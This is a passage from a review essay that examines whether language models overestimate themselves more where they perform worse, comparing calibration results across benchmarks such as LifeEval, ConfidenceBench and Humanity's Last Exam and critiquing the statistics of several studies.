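| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 89.2 | 0.509 | 67.1 | 0.640 |

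In the Qwen family, larger models were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on both tests. The Llama models hardly improved with size. The largest Gemma improved on TruthfulQA, but on the science questions it still couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance, although it answered 89% correctly. Most of the smallest models scored close to the guessing rate, so they may have had little information for judging their answers, like the weakest participants in McIntosh's puzzle experiment.

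Shen mainly wanted to find out when a small model's confidence is good enough to decide which answers need a human check. For each model and test, Shen looked for a confidence threshold above which the error rate would be no more than 20%, with a statistical guarantee. Only three of the 22 combinations had one. Two were Qwen models that could answer more than 93% of the science questions unchecked, mostly because they were already accurate, not because the threshold filtered out errors. Filtering by confidence made a substantial difference only for the largest Qwen model on TruthfulQA, where the 44% of answers above the threshold had an error rate of 14%, compared with about 21% overall.

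### Frontier models in 2026

Shen's models are small, and Omar's are two years old. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic and the exact wording of well-known books, with 50 on each. The other 50 asked for facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered the whole set three times.

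The less accurate models were mostly worse calibrated, with a correlation of −0.79 between accuracy and ECE across the 15 models. The correlation is still −0.71 without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the lowest accuracy (55.3%) and by far the highest ECE (0.344). Because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, these figures may understate how much more the weaker models overestimate themselves. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most accurate models, underestimated itself on all four types of question, while Flash-Lite was badly overconfident about spatial reasoning and book wording.

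Unlike Shen's models, these don't share one fixed level of confidence. On the unknowable questions, they usually stated 25%, the right figure for a blind guess among four options. Even Flash-Lite did, and it was slightly underconfident on those questions. Its problem was that nearly all its other confidences were between 80% and 100%. A constant-confidence explanation is therefore too simple for recent models, although a two-level version fits Flash-Lite, which seems to have had one level for guesses and another for everything else.

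The 15 models also provide fewer than 15 independent data points, because three are GPT-5 at different reasoning effort settings and all 15 come from three companies. The company's influence is easiest to see among models with similar scores.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5 | 0.083 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0 | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 0.198 |

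Gemini 2.5 Pro was as accurate as the others, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was about twice theirs. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was nine points less accurate than Pro but had a slightly lower ECE, 0.188. A single human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 70.5% with an ECE of 0.053, lower than any model's. So an accuracy of about 70% can come with quite good or quite bad calibration.

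GPT-5 Nano's result needs a small correction because the model refused or failed to give a usable answer to 18.7% of the questions. Most of these were about the wording of books, which OpenAI's models often declined to answer on copyright grounds. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each missing answer as a random one given with 25% confidence. Random answers are right 25% of the time, so on average these cases count as perfectly calibrated.

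*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) also found large and very reliable differences in average confidence between models. Six frontier models judged which answer a teenager had written and stated how sure they were. Their stated confidence predicted which model had answered better than it predicted whether the judgement was right. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the judgement was wrong.

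Models' self-ratings may still track their capability if researchers ask about something other than confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had models of different sizes rate themselves on several scales and correlated the average ratings with model size. On standard tasks, ratings of ability, understanding and effort all correlated more strongly with size than confidence did. The correlation for effort was strong and negative, meaning that larger models reported needing less effort for the same tasks. If these ratings do track capability, part of the flat confidence slope comes from asking about confidence, as nearly every study does. The effort ratings are not clear evidence of self-knowledge, though, because larger models could also have learned to describe tasks as easy, just as models seem to learn how sure to sound. All the correlations between size and self-rated competence also weakened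 on hard tasks.

### Why high scores flatter strong models

A model that always sounds sure will look well calibrated on any test where it is nearly always right. Most benchmarks are now easy for the strongest models and still hard for the weak ones, so in a comparison on one benchmark, a habit of high confidence doesn't hurt the strong models' measured calibration.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) shows this in models released in 2026, using two tests. In the first, the model reads values off pictures of charts. The second has 41 questions about a collection of invented financial documents, most of which require combining facts from several files. In the easier version, the model gets only the files that contain the answer. In the harder version, those files are mixed with irrelevant ones. Each model answered the document questions three times in each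 version.

| Model | Test | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Overestimation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Chart quiz | 97.1 | 97.9 | 0.8 |
| | Relevant files only | 82.9 | 98.5 | 15.6 |
| | Relevant files mixed with others | 78.9 | 97.7 | 18.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Chart quiz | 97.1 | 89.3 | −7.8 |
| | Relevant files only | 89.4 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| | Relevant files mixed with others | 80.5 | 88.2 | 7.7 |

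On the chart quiz, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol looks almost perfectly calibrated and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 looks underconfident. On the harder test with documents, Fable 5 is much better calibrated than GPT-5.6-sol, whose confidence did not fall. Given only the relevant files, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, and 21 of them were wrong. Fable 5's average confidence didn't change much either, but it was lower to begin with and so fit the harder test better. Choosing between the models by their calibration on the quiz would have meant picking the one that was worse calibrated on the documents.

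The exact gaps are uncertain. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Accepting these answers changed 46 of nearly 1,500 verdicts across the six models in this test, all in the models' favour. That average shift of about three points would not close GPT-5.6-sol's 16-point gap, but it could erase Fable 5's smaller one in the easier version of the test. Sánchez, who works for a company building tools for this kind of audit, also warns that the share of wrong answers given with high confidence depends on the scoring.

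The chart quiz also shows how one model can produce a Dunning-Kruger pattern. Five of the six models that took it scored between 94% and 97%, too close together for 102 answers per model to separate them reliably. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 84.3% and stated 97.8% confidence, an overestimate of 13.5 points. Over all six models, the confidence slope is −0.41, which would suggest that weaker models are more confident. Without Gemini-3.1-Pro it turns positive. And Gemini-3.1-Pro is hardly a weak model in general, as it had the highest accuracy of all 15 models on ConfidenceBench, where its ECE was 0.086. (The names suggest the same model, but the versions may differ.)

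Models that do well on other tests also overestimate themselves on harder ones. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 specialist questions, because leading models were already getting more than 90% on MMLU. On the new test, the leading models of the time had low accuracy and poor calibration. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) summarises work by Wen and colleagues, who found that larger models underestimated themselves on easy tasks and overestimated themselves on hard ones, while smaller models overestimated themselves on both. A study using only hard tasks would therefore have found overconfidence in both groups and missed the contrast between them on easy tasks.

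### Models compared at equal accuracy

One way to avoid this problem is to compare strong and weak models at equal accuracy, by giving the strong ones harder questions. If weak models are especially bad at judging themselves, they should still overestimate themselves more. If confidence is merely high for all models and questions, the difference should disappear.

Shen's two tests allow a rough version of the comparison. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 66.5% of the science questions right, with an ECE of 0.210. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model got 69.2% of the TruthfulQA questions right, with an ECE of 0.211. So when both models got about two thirds of their questions right, the weaker one was no worse calibrated. Gemma3-12B, the largest of the three, was the worst calibrated, with 67.1% on TruthfulQA and an ECE of 0.262.

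The two tests differ in more than difficulty. TruthfulQA's questions are built around popular misconceptions, and a model that has learned one may be confidently wrong, as Dunning describes for people who follow a false rule. That could make the larger models look worse than they would on equally difficult science questions. A better experiment would draw both sets of questions from the same subjects and choose them so that each model got, say, 60% right. It would measure accuracy on separate questions so that luck didn't affect the choice.

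Models with similar accuracy can still differ in calibration. Three small models scored between 41% and 43% on TruthfulQA, but Gemma3-4B, the largest of them, had an expected calibration error of 0.541, compared with 0.412 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.425 for Llama3.2-3B. Along with Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on ConfidenceBench, this suggests that how a developer trains its models affects overestimation at least as much as how capable they are.

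## Comparisons across tasks: does one model overestimate itself more where it does worse?

Comparing one model's self-assessments across tasks rules out differences between developers' training as an explanation. If a model overestimates itself more on questions about COBOL than on questions about Python, the reason must lie in the questions or in what the model knows about them. People who use only one model also need this comparison, because it could help them learn when to distrust that model. However, two sets of questions rarely differ only in difficulty.

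### Thirty-seven programming languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* makes the most direct claim that a single model overestimates itself more where it does worse. Six models, ranging from Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi-3 to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of 25 programming languages and between 90 and 987 in each of 12 others. The standard deviation in a model's accuracy due to chance is at most 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 questions and about five for Ceylon, the language with 90, so chance variation in the scores is a minor concern here.

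The paper compares accuracy in each programming language with two measures of confidence. Absolute confidence is the average of the numbers from 0 to 1 that the model stated with its answers. Relative confidence is an Elo score calculated from the model's choices between pairs of questions. Its charts show more overconfidence in languages where the models did badly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript, the models were better calibrated or even underconfident.

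Those charts are the only direct evidence for the claim, because the paper's correlations measure something else. The main one is a rank correlation of 0.775 between accuracy in a language and a quantity that the paper labels "overestimation (AC - RC)". That quantity is absolute confidence minus relative confidence, and accuracy does not enter into it. Writing $\beta_{\text{abs}}$ and $\beta_{\text{rel}}$ for the slopes of the two confidence measures on accuracy $A$,

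$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(\text{AC}-\text{RC},\,A)}{\operatorname{var}(A)} = \beta_{\text{abs}} - \beta_{\text{rel}}$$

A positive correlation therefore means that absolute confidence rises more steeply with accuracy than relative confidence does. Both slopes could be below 1, or both above it. This analysis avoids double-dipping, but only because it leaves out the performance the models were supposed to estimate.

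The sign is also a problem for the paper's conclusion, because a Dunning-Kruger pattern would give a negative correlation. In discussing this result, the paper says that overestimation is higher for models and languages with higher performance, which contradicts its abstract. The quantity may be mislabelled and really be confidence minus accuracy, as the paper defines it elsewhere. In that case the result would count against the Dunning-Kruger pattern. It would support the pattern only if the subtraction were also reversed, to accuracy minus confidence.

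A further problem with relative confidence is that the researchers rescaled each model's Elo scores so that its lowest-rated question got 0 and its highest-rated got 1. If the scores are spread evenly, average relative confidence is 0.5 for every model. A model with 90% accuracy then seems to underestimate itself by 40 points, and one with 30% accuracy seems to overestimate itself by 20. The paper reports that the curves for relative confidence and accuracy cross, and suggests that the better models may be underconfident, but the rescaling alone could produce that crossing.

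The paper also reports correlations across models, but all three coefficients and P values are identical to those across languages. The P value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ can't come from six models. Six models can be ranked in only 720 ways, so even a perfect rank correlation has a P value of about 0.003, and a correlation of 0.775 has one of about 0.07. With 37 data points, a correlation of 0.775 does give a P value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Most likely, someone copied the rows for languages into the rows for models, so the between-model claim has no usable correlation to support it.

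The researchers also fine-tuned models on eight languages, one at a time or all together, and ran a separate test in which models wrote code instead of choosing an answer.

| Setting | Languages | Rank correlation | Ordinary (Pearson) correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no extra training | 37 | 0.775 | 0.640 |
| After training on all eight languages | 8 | 0.831 | 0.755 |
| After training on one language | 8 | 0.921 | 0.883 |
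| Writing code | 8 | 0.734 | 0.625 |

The paper's results don't firmly support its conclusions that specialised training strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect and that the effect is "much weaker" when models write code. If the code-writing correlation was calculated from eight languages, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.95, which easily includes the other three figures. The paper also appears to compare the specialised models with the 37-language result, so the languages differ as well as the training. All these correlations use the same difference between two kinds of confidence. Training a model on one language probably raises both its accuracy and its stated confidence in that language, which would strengthen the correlation even if the model's confidence had become more appropriate.

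A similar ambiguity affects the result on rare languages. The paper reports correlations of 0.68 to 0.80 between a language's position in three popularity rankings and the models' perceived performance, and presents them as evidence that models are more overconfident in rarer languages. But perceived performance measures only confidence and doesn't subtract accuracy. The paper also doesn't specify how the rankings are coded. If the most popular language has rank 1, the models were more confident in rare languages, which would be a striking failure. If higher numbers mean more popular languages, the models were less confident in rare ones, as they should be.

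That leaves the charts, which are plausible. Whenever the slope of confidence against accuracy is below 1, overestimation falls as accuracy rises. According to the appendix, the pattern was less apparent in Mistral and Phi-3, which did badly in most languages and generally overestimated themselves. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* acknowledges that the effect may be purely statistical but recommends investigating cognitive explanations first, and its analysis gives no reason for that order.

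### Guessing when someone will die

A better test would set each question's difficulty in advance, independently of the model's score, and keep everything else about the questions the same. Michael and colleagues built such a test, LifeEval. The model receives an American's sex and an age the person has reached, and guesses the age at death. It also states the probability that its guess is within a given margin of the truth (1, 5, 10 or 20 years). There are 808 combinations of sex, age and margin.

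No real person's death decides whether the guess was right. The team calculated the probability of success from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. For a guess $g$ and a margin of $r$ years, about a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, the probability is

$$p(g, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i(a,s)\; q_i(s)$$

Here $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$, and $q_i(s)$ is the chance that someone who has reached age $i$ dies at that age. If a model guesses that a 25-year-old man will die at 78, and the margin is five years, the formula adds up his chances of dying at each age from 73 to 83. The model's overestimation on that question is its stated confidence minus the resulting probability.

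Each question also has a best possible guess, the one most likely to succeed. The team defined difficulty as 1 minus that guess's probability of success. For example, nobody can reliably predict a death to within a year, but predicting the death of an 80-year-old to within 20 years is easy. A lucky or unlucky score can't create a pattern here, because luck affects neither the measure of difficulty nor the measure of success.

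The 11 models still showed the pattern. On the hardest questions, which had a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% confidence on average and the true probability was 9.6%, so they overestimated themselves by about 25 points. On the easiest, which had a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, so they underestimated themselves by about 12 points. Between the hardest and easiest questions, the true probability rose by 82 points and confidence by 46, a confidence slope of about 0.56.

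The team also fitted a line for each model relating overestimation to difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means overestimation stays the same as questions get harder, and a coefficient of 1 means it rises ten points for every ten-point drop in the best possible probability. Since nearly all the models guessed almost as well as the tables allow, the coefficient is roughly 1 minus the confidence slope.

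| Model | Type | True probability of success (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4 | 57.2 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8 | 53.4 | 0.092 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5 | 53.1 | 0.180 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2 | 54.1 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0 | 49.8 | 0.327 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8 | 63.6 | 0.192 |
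| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5 | 59.8 | 0.604 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3 | 63.7 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5 | 72.0 | 0.874 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4 | 59.9 | 0.941 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0 | 79.8 | 0.996 |

The coefficient averages 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models, so the confidence slopes are roughly 0.83 and 0.27. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash is grouped with the chat models, but it may well have been reasoning at length too, since it scored 96.5% on a set of logic puzzles where the other chat models scored below 40%. Without it, the chat models' average coefficient rises to 0.84.

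Ten of the 11 models had almost the same average chance of success at guessing lifespans, between 53.0% and 54.5%, against a maximum of 56.8%. Their average confidence ranged from 49.8% to 79.8%, a spread that differences in skill can't explain. The two extremes, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3, come from the same company and differ by one percentage point in success but by 30 in confidence.

LifeEval is also evidence against the dual-burden account as a general explanation. Its questions were hard only because death is unpredictable, and the models guessed nearly as well as anyone could. A model can therefore show the hard-easy effect on a task where it has almost no skill left to gain. The chat models went wrong by not adequately accounting for how much the margin matters. The dual burden may still apply in COBOL, where the models do lack knowledge, but the hard-easy effect can't serve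 as evidence for it there.

Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to noise: confidence is an imperfect signal of accuracy, so it responds less than accuracy does when difficulty changes, much as regression to the mean would predict. Confidence does respond less in these data, but the appeal to noise needs qualification. Random errors in the stated numbers would mostly cancel out in an average over hundreds of questions. The limit at 0% would push the average up somewhat on the hardest ones, but random errors wouldn't naturally turn 9.6% into 34.2%. The question also states the margin outright, so the model doesn't have to guess the difficulty. Claude Haiku 3's result looks more like a habitual level of confidence than like noise. Noise could explain the effect only if it affected how a model converts a margin into a probability, and if a cautious model responded by staying close to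 some typical value.

The contrast between reasoning and chat models is also hard to interpret, because the life tables are public and some models may have memorised them. The team had Claude Sonnet 4 check every response for signs of memorisation. It found strong evidence in 72% of DeepSeek-R1's responses, 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 50% of o3's, but in none of Claude Haiku 3's or GPT-4o's. Several of the models with the smallest hard-easy coefficients may therefore have been recalling the answer instead of judging their own uncertainty.

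Restricting the analysis to responses with no evidence of memorisation leaves only 35 to 45 questions for each of those three models, too few to be informative. The two Claude reasoning models showed strong evidence of memorisation in fewer than 1% of responses. On the several hundred responses with no evidence of it, their coefficients were 0.177 and 0.264, while the chat models averaged 0.728 on such responses. So the difference between the two groups probably doesn't come from memorisation alone, though the comparison now depends mainly on two models from one company, one of which also did the judging.

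LifeEval is a single, unusual task, as the team points out. A model can judge how hard a LifeEval question is from the question itself, which it can't do when, for example, it has a false belief about COBOL syntax. If anything, adjusting confidence should be easier on LifeEval than on most tests, which makes the chat models' results more worrying.

### When the format and subject change too

The same 11 models also answered questions from existing tests. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 show the range of results. Each cell gives accuracy, then average confidence, then overestimation in points.

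| Questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic puzzles | 36%, 86%, +50 | 45%, 71%, +26 | 97%, 82%, −15 |
| True-or-false trivia | 85%, 93%, +8 | 84%, 92%, +8 | 86%, 83%, −3 |
| School science | 97%, 92%, −5 | 97%, 92%, −5 | 98%, 83%, −15 |
| Reading comprehension | 93%, 79%, −14 | 99%, 83%, −16 | 98%, 76%, −22 |

GPT-4o's accuracy varied by 61 points across the four sets, but its confidence rose only about 0.04 points for each point of accuracy. The logic puzzles were not hard for o3. It underestimated itself on all four sets, but least on the trivia, where it was least accurate, so a model can have a shallow confidence slope without being overconfident on any set.

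All 11 models were more accurate on reading comprehension than on trivia but less confident, so difficulty doesn't explain everything in this table. The format may be partly responsible. For trivia, models stated a single confidence in their answer, whereas for reading comprehension they had to divide their confidence among four options, so any points they gave to the wrong options reduced what was left for the right one. Format can't be the whole reason, though, because most models were confident on the science questions, which used the same four-option format. The logic puzzles raise another concern, because Michael and colleagues kept only the 86 of 230 questions that every model had answered in a usable form.

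On the unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that models usually stated 25% confidence but were right considerably more often than that. This is a clear exception to the rule that harder questions bring more overestimation, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. Evidently a model can lower its confidence a long way when a question is visibly impossible. Overestimation is a problem on questions that look answerable, which fits Kruger and Dunning's remark about Slovenian proverbs.

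Sánchez's document test has an easier and a harder version with the same questions. On the harder version, GPT-5.6-sol's confidence fell by about 0.2 points for each point of accuracy it lost, and Claude Fable 5's fell by about 0.4. These slopes are well below 1, as in the LifeEval results. They are rough estimates because each model gave only 123 answers per version, and GPT-5.6-sol's 4-point fall in accuracy could be due to chance.

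### Questions that survive because someone got them wrong

In all these comparisons, someone chose the questions. Favouring questions that people or models tend to get wrong lowers accuracy without necessarily lowering confidence, which can produce overestimation.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that people answer many general-knowledge quiz questions by using cues. Someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger might pick the one with a team in the top football league. When only one of the two cities had such a team, that city was larger in 91% of cases, so a person who has learned this from experience can reasonably state about 90% confidence. But quiz writers like questions where the obvious cue misleads. Almost everyone gets it wrong when asked whether New York or Rome is farther north (the answer is Rome). A quiz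 full of such questions will make people with well-founded confidence look overconfident.

To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. One set had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. For the other, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 largest in West Germany and asked which city was bigger in each of the 300 possible pairs.

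| Questions | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Overestimation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, chosen by a quiz writer | 66.7 | 52.9 | 13.8 |
| City pairs, chosen at random | 70.8 | 71.7 | −0.9 |

Overconfidence disappeared when the questions were drawn at random. It returned when the team picked out 50 city pairs that had been as hard for the students as the general-knowledge questions, so the subject matter wasn't responsible. A second experiment with 97 other students gave similar results, with overestimation of 2 to 4 points on random city pairs and 14 to 16 on the chosen questions.

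The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected that the random questions were also easier, so the ordinary hard-easy effect could explain the difference. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, answered by reviewing 130 sets of two-option questions. Average confidence was 73% for both the 95 chosen sets and the 35 random ones. Accuracy was 64% on the chosen sets, an overestimation of 9 points, and 72% on the random ones, an overestimation of 1 point. They then compared only hard sets of equal difficulty, all averaging 65% accuracy, and found overestimation of 10 points on the chosen sets and 5 on the random ones. Choosing the questions therefore matters even at equal difficulty, but Griffin and Tversky were partly right, since some overestimation remained on hard random questions.

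Juslin and colleagues then asked how much of the hard-easy effect would remain after correction. They looked at the slope of overestimation on accuracy, which is the slope of confidence on accuracy minus 1.

| Data | Slope of overestimation on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95 chosen sets | −0.72 |
| 35 random sets | −0.53 |
| 17 random sets from their own laboratory | −0.63 |
| The same, corrected for the ends of the scale | −0.41 |
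| The same, corrected for double-dipping | −0.42 |
| The same, with both corrections | −0.20 (not distinguishable from zero) |

To correct for the ends of the scale, they estimated how much random error people make when they turn a feeling of confidence into a number. An error with a standard deviation of about 14 points fitted the data, and that error alone would produce a slope of −0.22. To correct for double-dipping, they measured accuracy on half the questions and overestimation on the other half. They warn that errors in the two corrections may add up. Even so, most of the hard-easy effect in these human data seems to have come from the method.

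The same can't be true of the chat models on LifeEval, where there was no double-dipping to correct. Their average coefficient of 0.732 corresponds to a slope of about −0.73, much steeper than the −0.20 that remained for people after correction. The reasoning models' coefficient of 0.168 is close to the corrected human figure. The comparison is loose because people answered two-option trivia questions on a scale that began at 50%, but it suggests that measurement error alone doesn't explain the chat models' insensitivity to difficulty.

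### A test made of questions that models failed

Test-writers for language models often go further than quiz writers and discard the questions that models get right. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, one of the best-known tests, specialists tried their questions on several leading models before submitting them (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). A short-answer question went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better than chance. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed and went to human reviewers, who narrowed them to the final set, now 2,500. Phan and colleagues accept that low scores are "partially by design".

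High overestimation is partly by design too. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, half with 90% confidence and half with 50%. It gets 50 of the first group wrong and 250 of the second. A test-writer who keeps only those 300 questions has a test on which the model's average confidence was 57% and its accuracy was zero. In general, a calibrated model's average confidence on the questions it missed is

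$$\frac{\operatorname{E}[c\,(1-c)]}{\operatorname{E}[1-c]}$$

where $c$ is its confidence and the averages run over all the questions it tried. This is above zero unless the model was completely certain of every right answer and gave zero confidence to every wrong one.

When the test came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and had a calibration error of 89. This figure is a root-mean-square version of ECE, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

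$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl(\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr)^2}$$

It can't be smaller than the overestimation, so GPT-4o's average confidence was at most about 92%. That average also can't have been much below 82%, because no gap can exceed 100 points.

The filter could explain a large part of the overestimation, but it probably can't explain confidence that high on its own. The formula implies that a calibrated model's average confidence on its misses can't exceed its accuracy on all the questions it tried. The models used as the filter all failed on about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, so none of them can have been right on much more than 80%, and most were probably right less often. Phan and colleagues also reasonably argue that models should recognise such questions as beyond them. For example, one question is how many paired tendons a small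 bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A model without special knowledge of bird anatomy has good reason to doubt its answer, regardless of how the question was selected.

The filter also lets through questions whose official answer is wrong, because every competent model will seem to fail them. Suppose that 2% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key. Nearly all of those 1,400 would pass the filter and make up about 11% of the 13,000, and reviewers would then have to catch them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the test's makers partly replicated this. A model that answers such a question correctly with 95% confidence is counted as badly overconfident.

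The filter affects newer models less, because the question writers didn't have to find questions that those models got wrong. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 55.5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard also reports calibration errors, and the table below shows some of its results from late November 2026. The last column adds accuracy and calibration error to give the highest average confidence the model could have stated.

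| Model or position | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 54.8 | 39 | 94 |
| Second place | 46.5 | 20 | 67 |
| Third place | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 92 |

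More accurate models have smaller calibration errors. Across the 53 entries with both figures, the correlation is −0.83, and calibration error falls by 1.02 points for each additional point of accuracy, which is about what we would see if every model reported the same high confidence. Rising accuracy alone would therefore have produced most of the improvement in calibration error since 2025. Accuracy doesn't explain every difference, though. The models in second and third place have almost the same accuracy, but one has less than half the calibration error of the other.

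Scale Labs also announced in September 2026 that an updated version of the test, HLE-Rolling, had replaced some easy questions with harder ones. The change keeps the test useful for ranking strong models but lowers their accuracy. Unless their confidence falls as much, they will look more overconfident on the new version.

Phan and colleagues treat high calibration error as a sign that models make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model can do either without the other. A model that invents every answer but states 0% confidence each time has no calibration error, while one that is always right but states 0% has the largest error possible. The objection matters less for the models on this test that state around 90% confidence and are nearly always wrong. It matters more as scores rise, because a large error could then come from underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

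Selecting trick questions doesn't excuse overestimation when the test-taker knows about the selection. Gigerenzer's students seem to have allowed for trick questions when judging the quiz as a whole. When asked how many of the 50 general-knowledge questions they had got right, they were off by only about one on average, even though they were far too confident in single answers. On the random city pairs, which had no trick questions, they underestimated their score by about nine in every 50.

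The model that Khaitan and colleagues tested had similar information and didn't use it. It chose the problems itself, could tell from its information that they were open, and could infer that mathematicians had failed to solve them. Its forecasts averaged 0.62, so if they had been calibrated, about 62% of the problems would have worked out, even if it chose the ones with the highest forecasts. Only about 10% did. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.351. Forecasting 50% every time would have given a better score of 0.25.

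## Item-by-item confidence: can weaker models tell their right answers from their wrong ones?

If the dual-burden account is right, a weak model's confidence should separate its right answers from its wrong ones less well than a strong model's does. In Shen's tests of small models, AUROC rose with size in one family and less consistently in the other two. Other studies reach conflicting conclusions, partly because AUROC depends on how good a model is at the task, even if the model makes perfect use of the information it has.

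### Why weak performers have a low AUROC

Signal detection theory, which McIntosh and colleagues applied to people, shows how strongly AUROC depends on accuracy. It measures skill at choosing between two options as $d'$, which is 0 for a guesser and rises as the evidence separates the options more clearly. An ideal test-taker would base its confidence only on the strength of the evidence for each answer, so its $d'$ determines both its accuracy and its AUROC.

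| $d'$ | Accuracy | AUROC with perfect insight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All four of these test-takers assess their own answers as accurately as their information allows, but the weaker ones still have lower AUROCs because they have less information. We should therefore expect weak models to be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The more interesting claim is that weak models also make poorer use of the information they have.

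Meta-$d'$ is meant to test that claim. It is the $d'$ that an ideal test-taker would have needed to produce the observed confidence ratings. Because it is in the same units as the actual $d'$, dividing meta-$d'$ by $d'$ should remove the effect of task performance. For example, an AUROC of 0.66 corresponds to a meta-$d'$ of about 1. If the model got 69% of the answers right, its actual $d'$ was also 1, so the ratio is 1. If it got 84% right, its $d'$ was 2 and the ratio is only 0.5, because its confidence ratings reflected only half of its sensitivity. The ratio can also exceed 1 if the test-taker picks up more information between answering and rating.

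*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the", with at least 10,000 trials per task. Every ratio fell between 0.5 and 1, so all three models used much of their information but lost some. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's $d'$ was more than twice that of either other model, but its ratio was not clearly higher in practical terms. On the speech-or-writing task, DeepSeek had the highest $d'$ and the lowest ratio, 0.21 below GPT-5's. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that models that perform worse also use their information less well.

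Servajean and Servajean note that recent work has challenged the long-held view that the ratio is independent of task performance and of how confident someone generally is. The ratio is also unstable for very weak performers, who are the main focus of research on the Dunning-Kruger effect. When a model barely beats chance, $d'$ is close to zero, and dividing by it turns a small measurement error into a large one.

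The theory also needs a choice between two fixed alternatives, which rules out most tests of language models, including questions such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one team that got around this by converting multiple-choice questions into two-option ones. For free answers, some researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives. But then both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ come from the same table of confidence against correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1 whatever the model does.

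### How an answer scorer produced a finding

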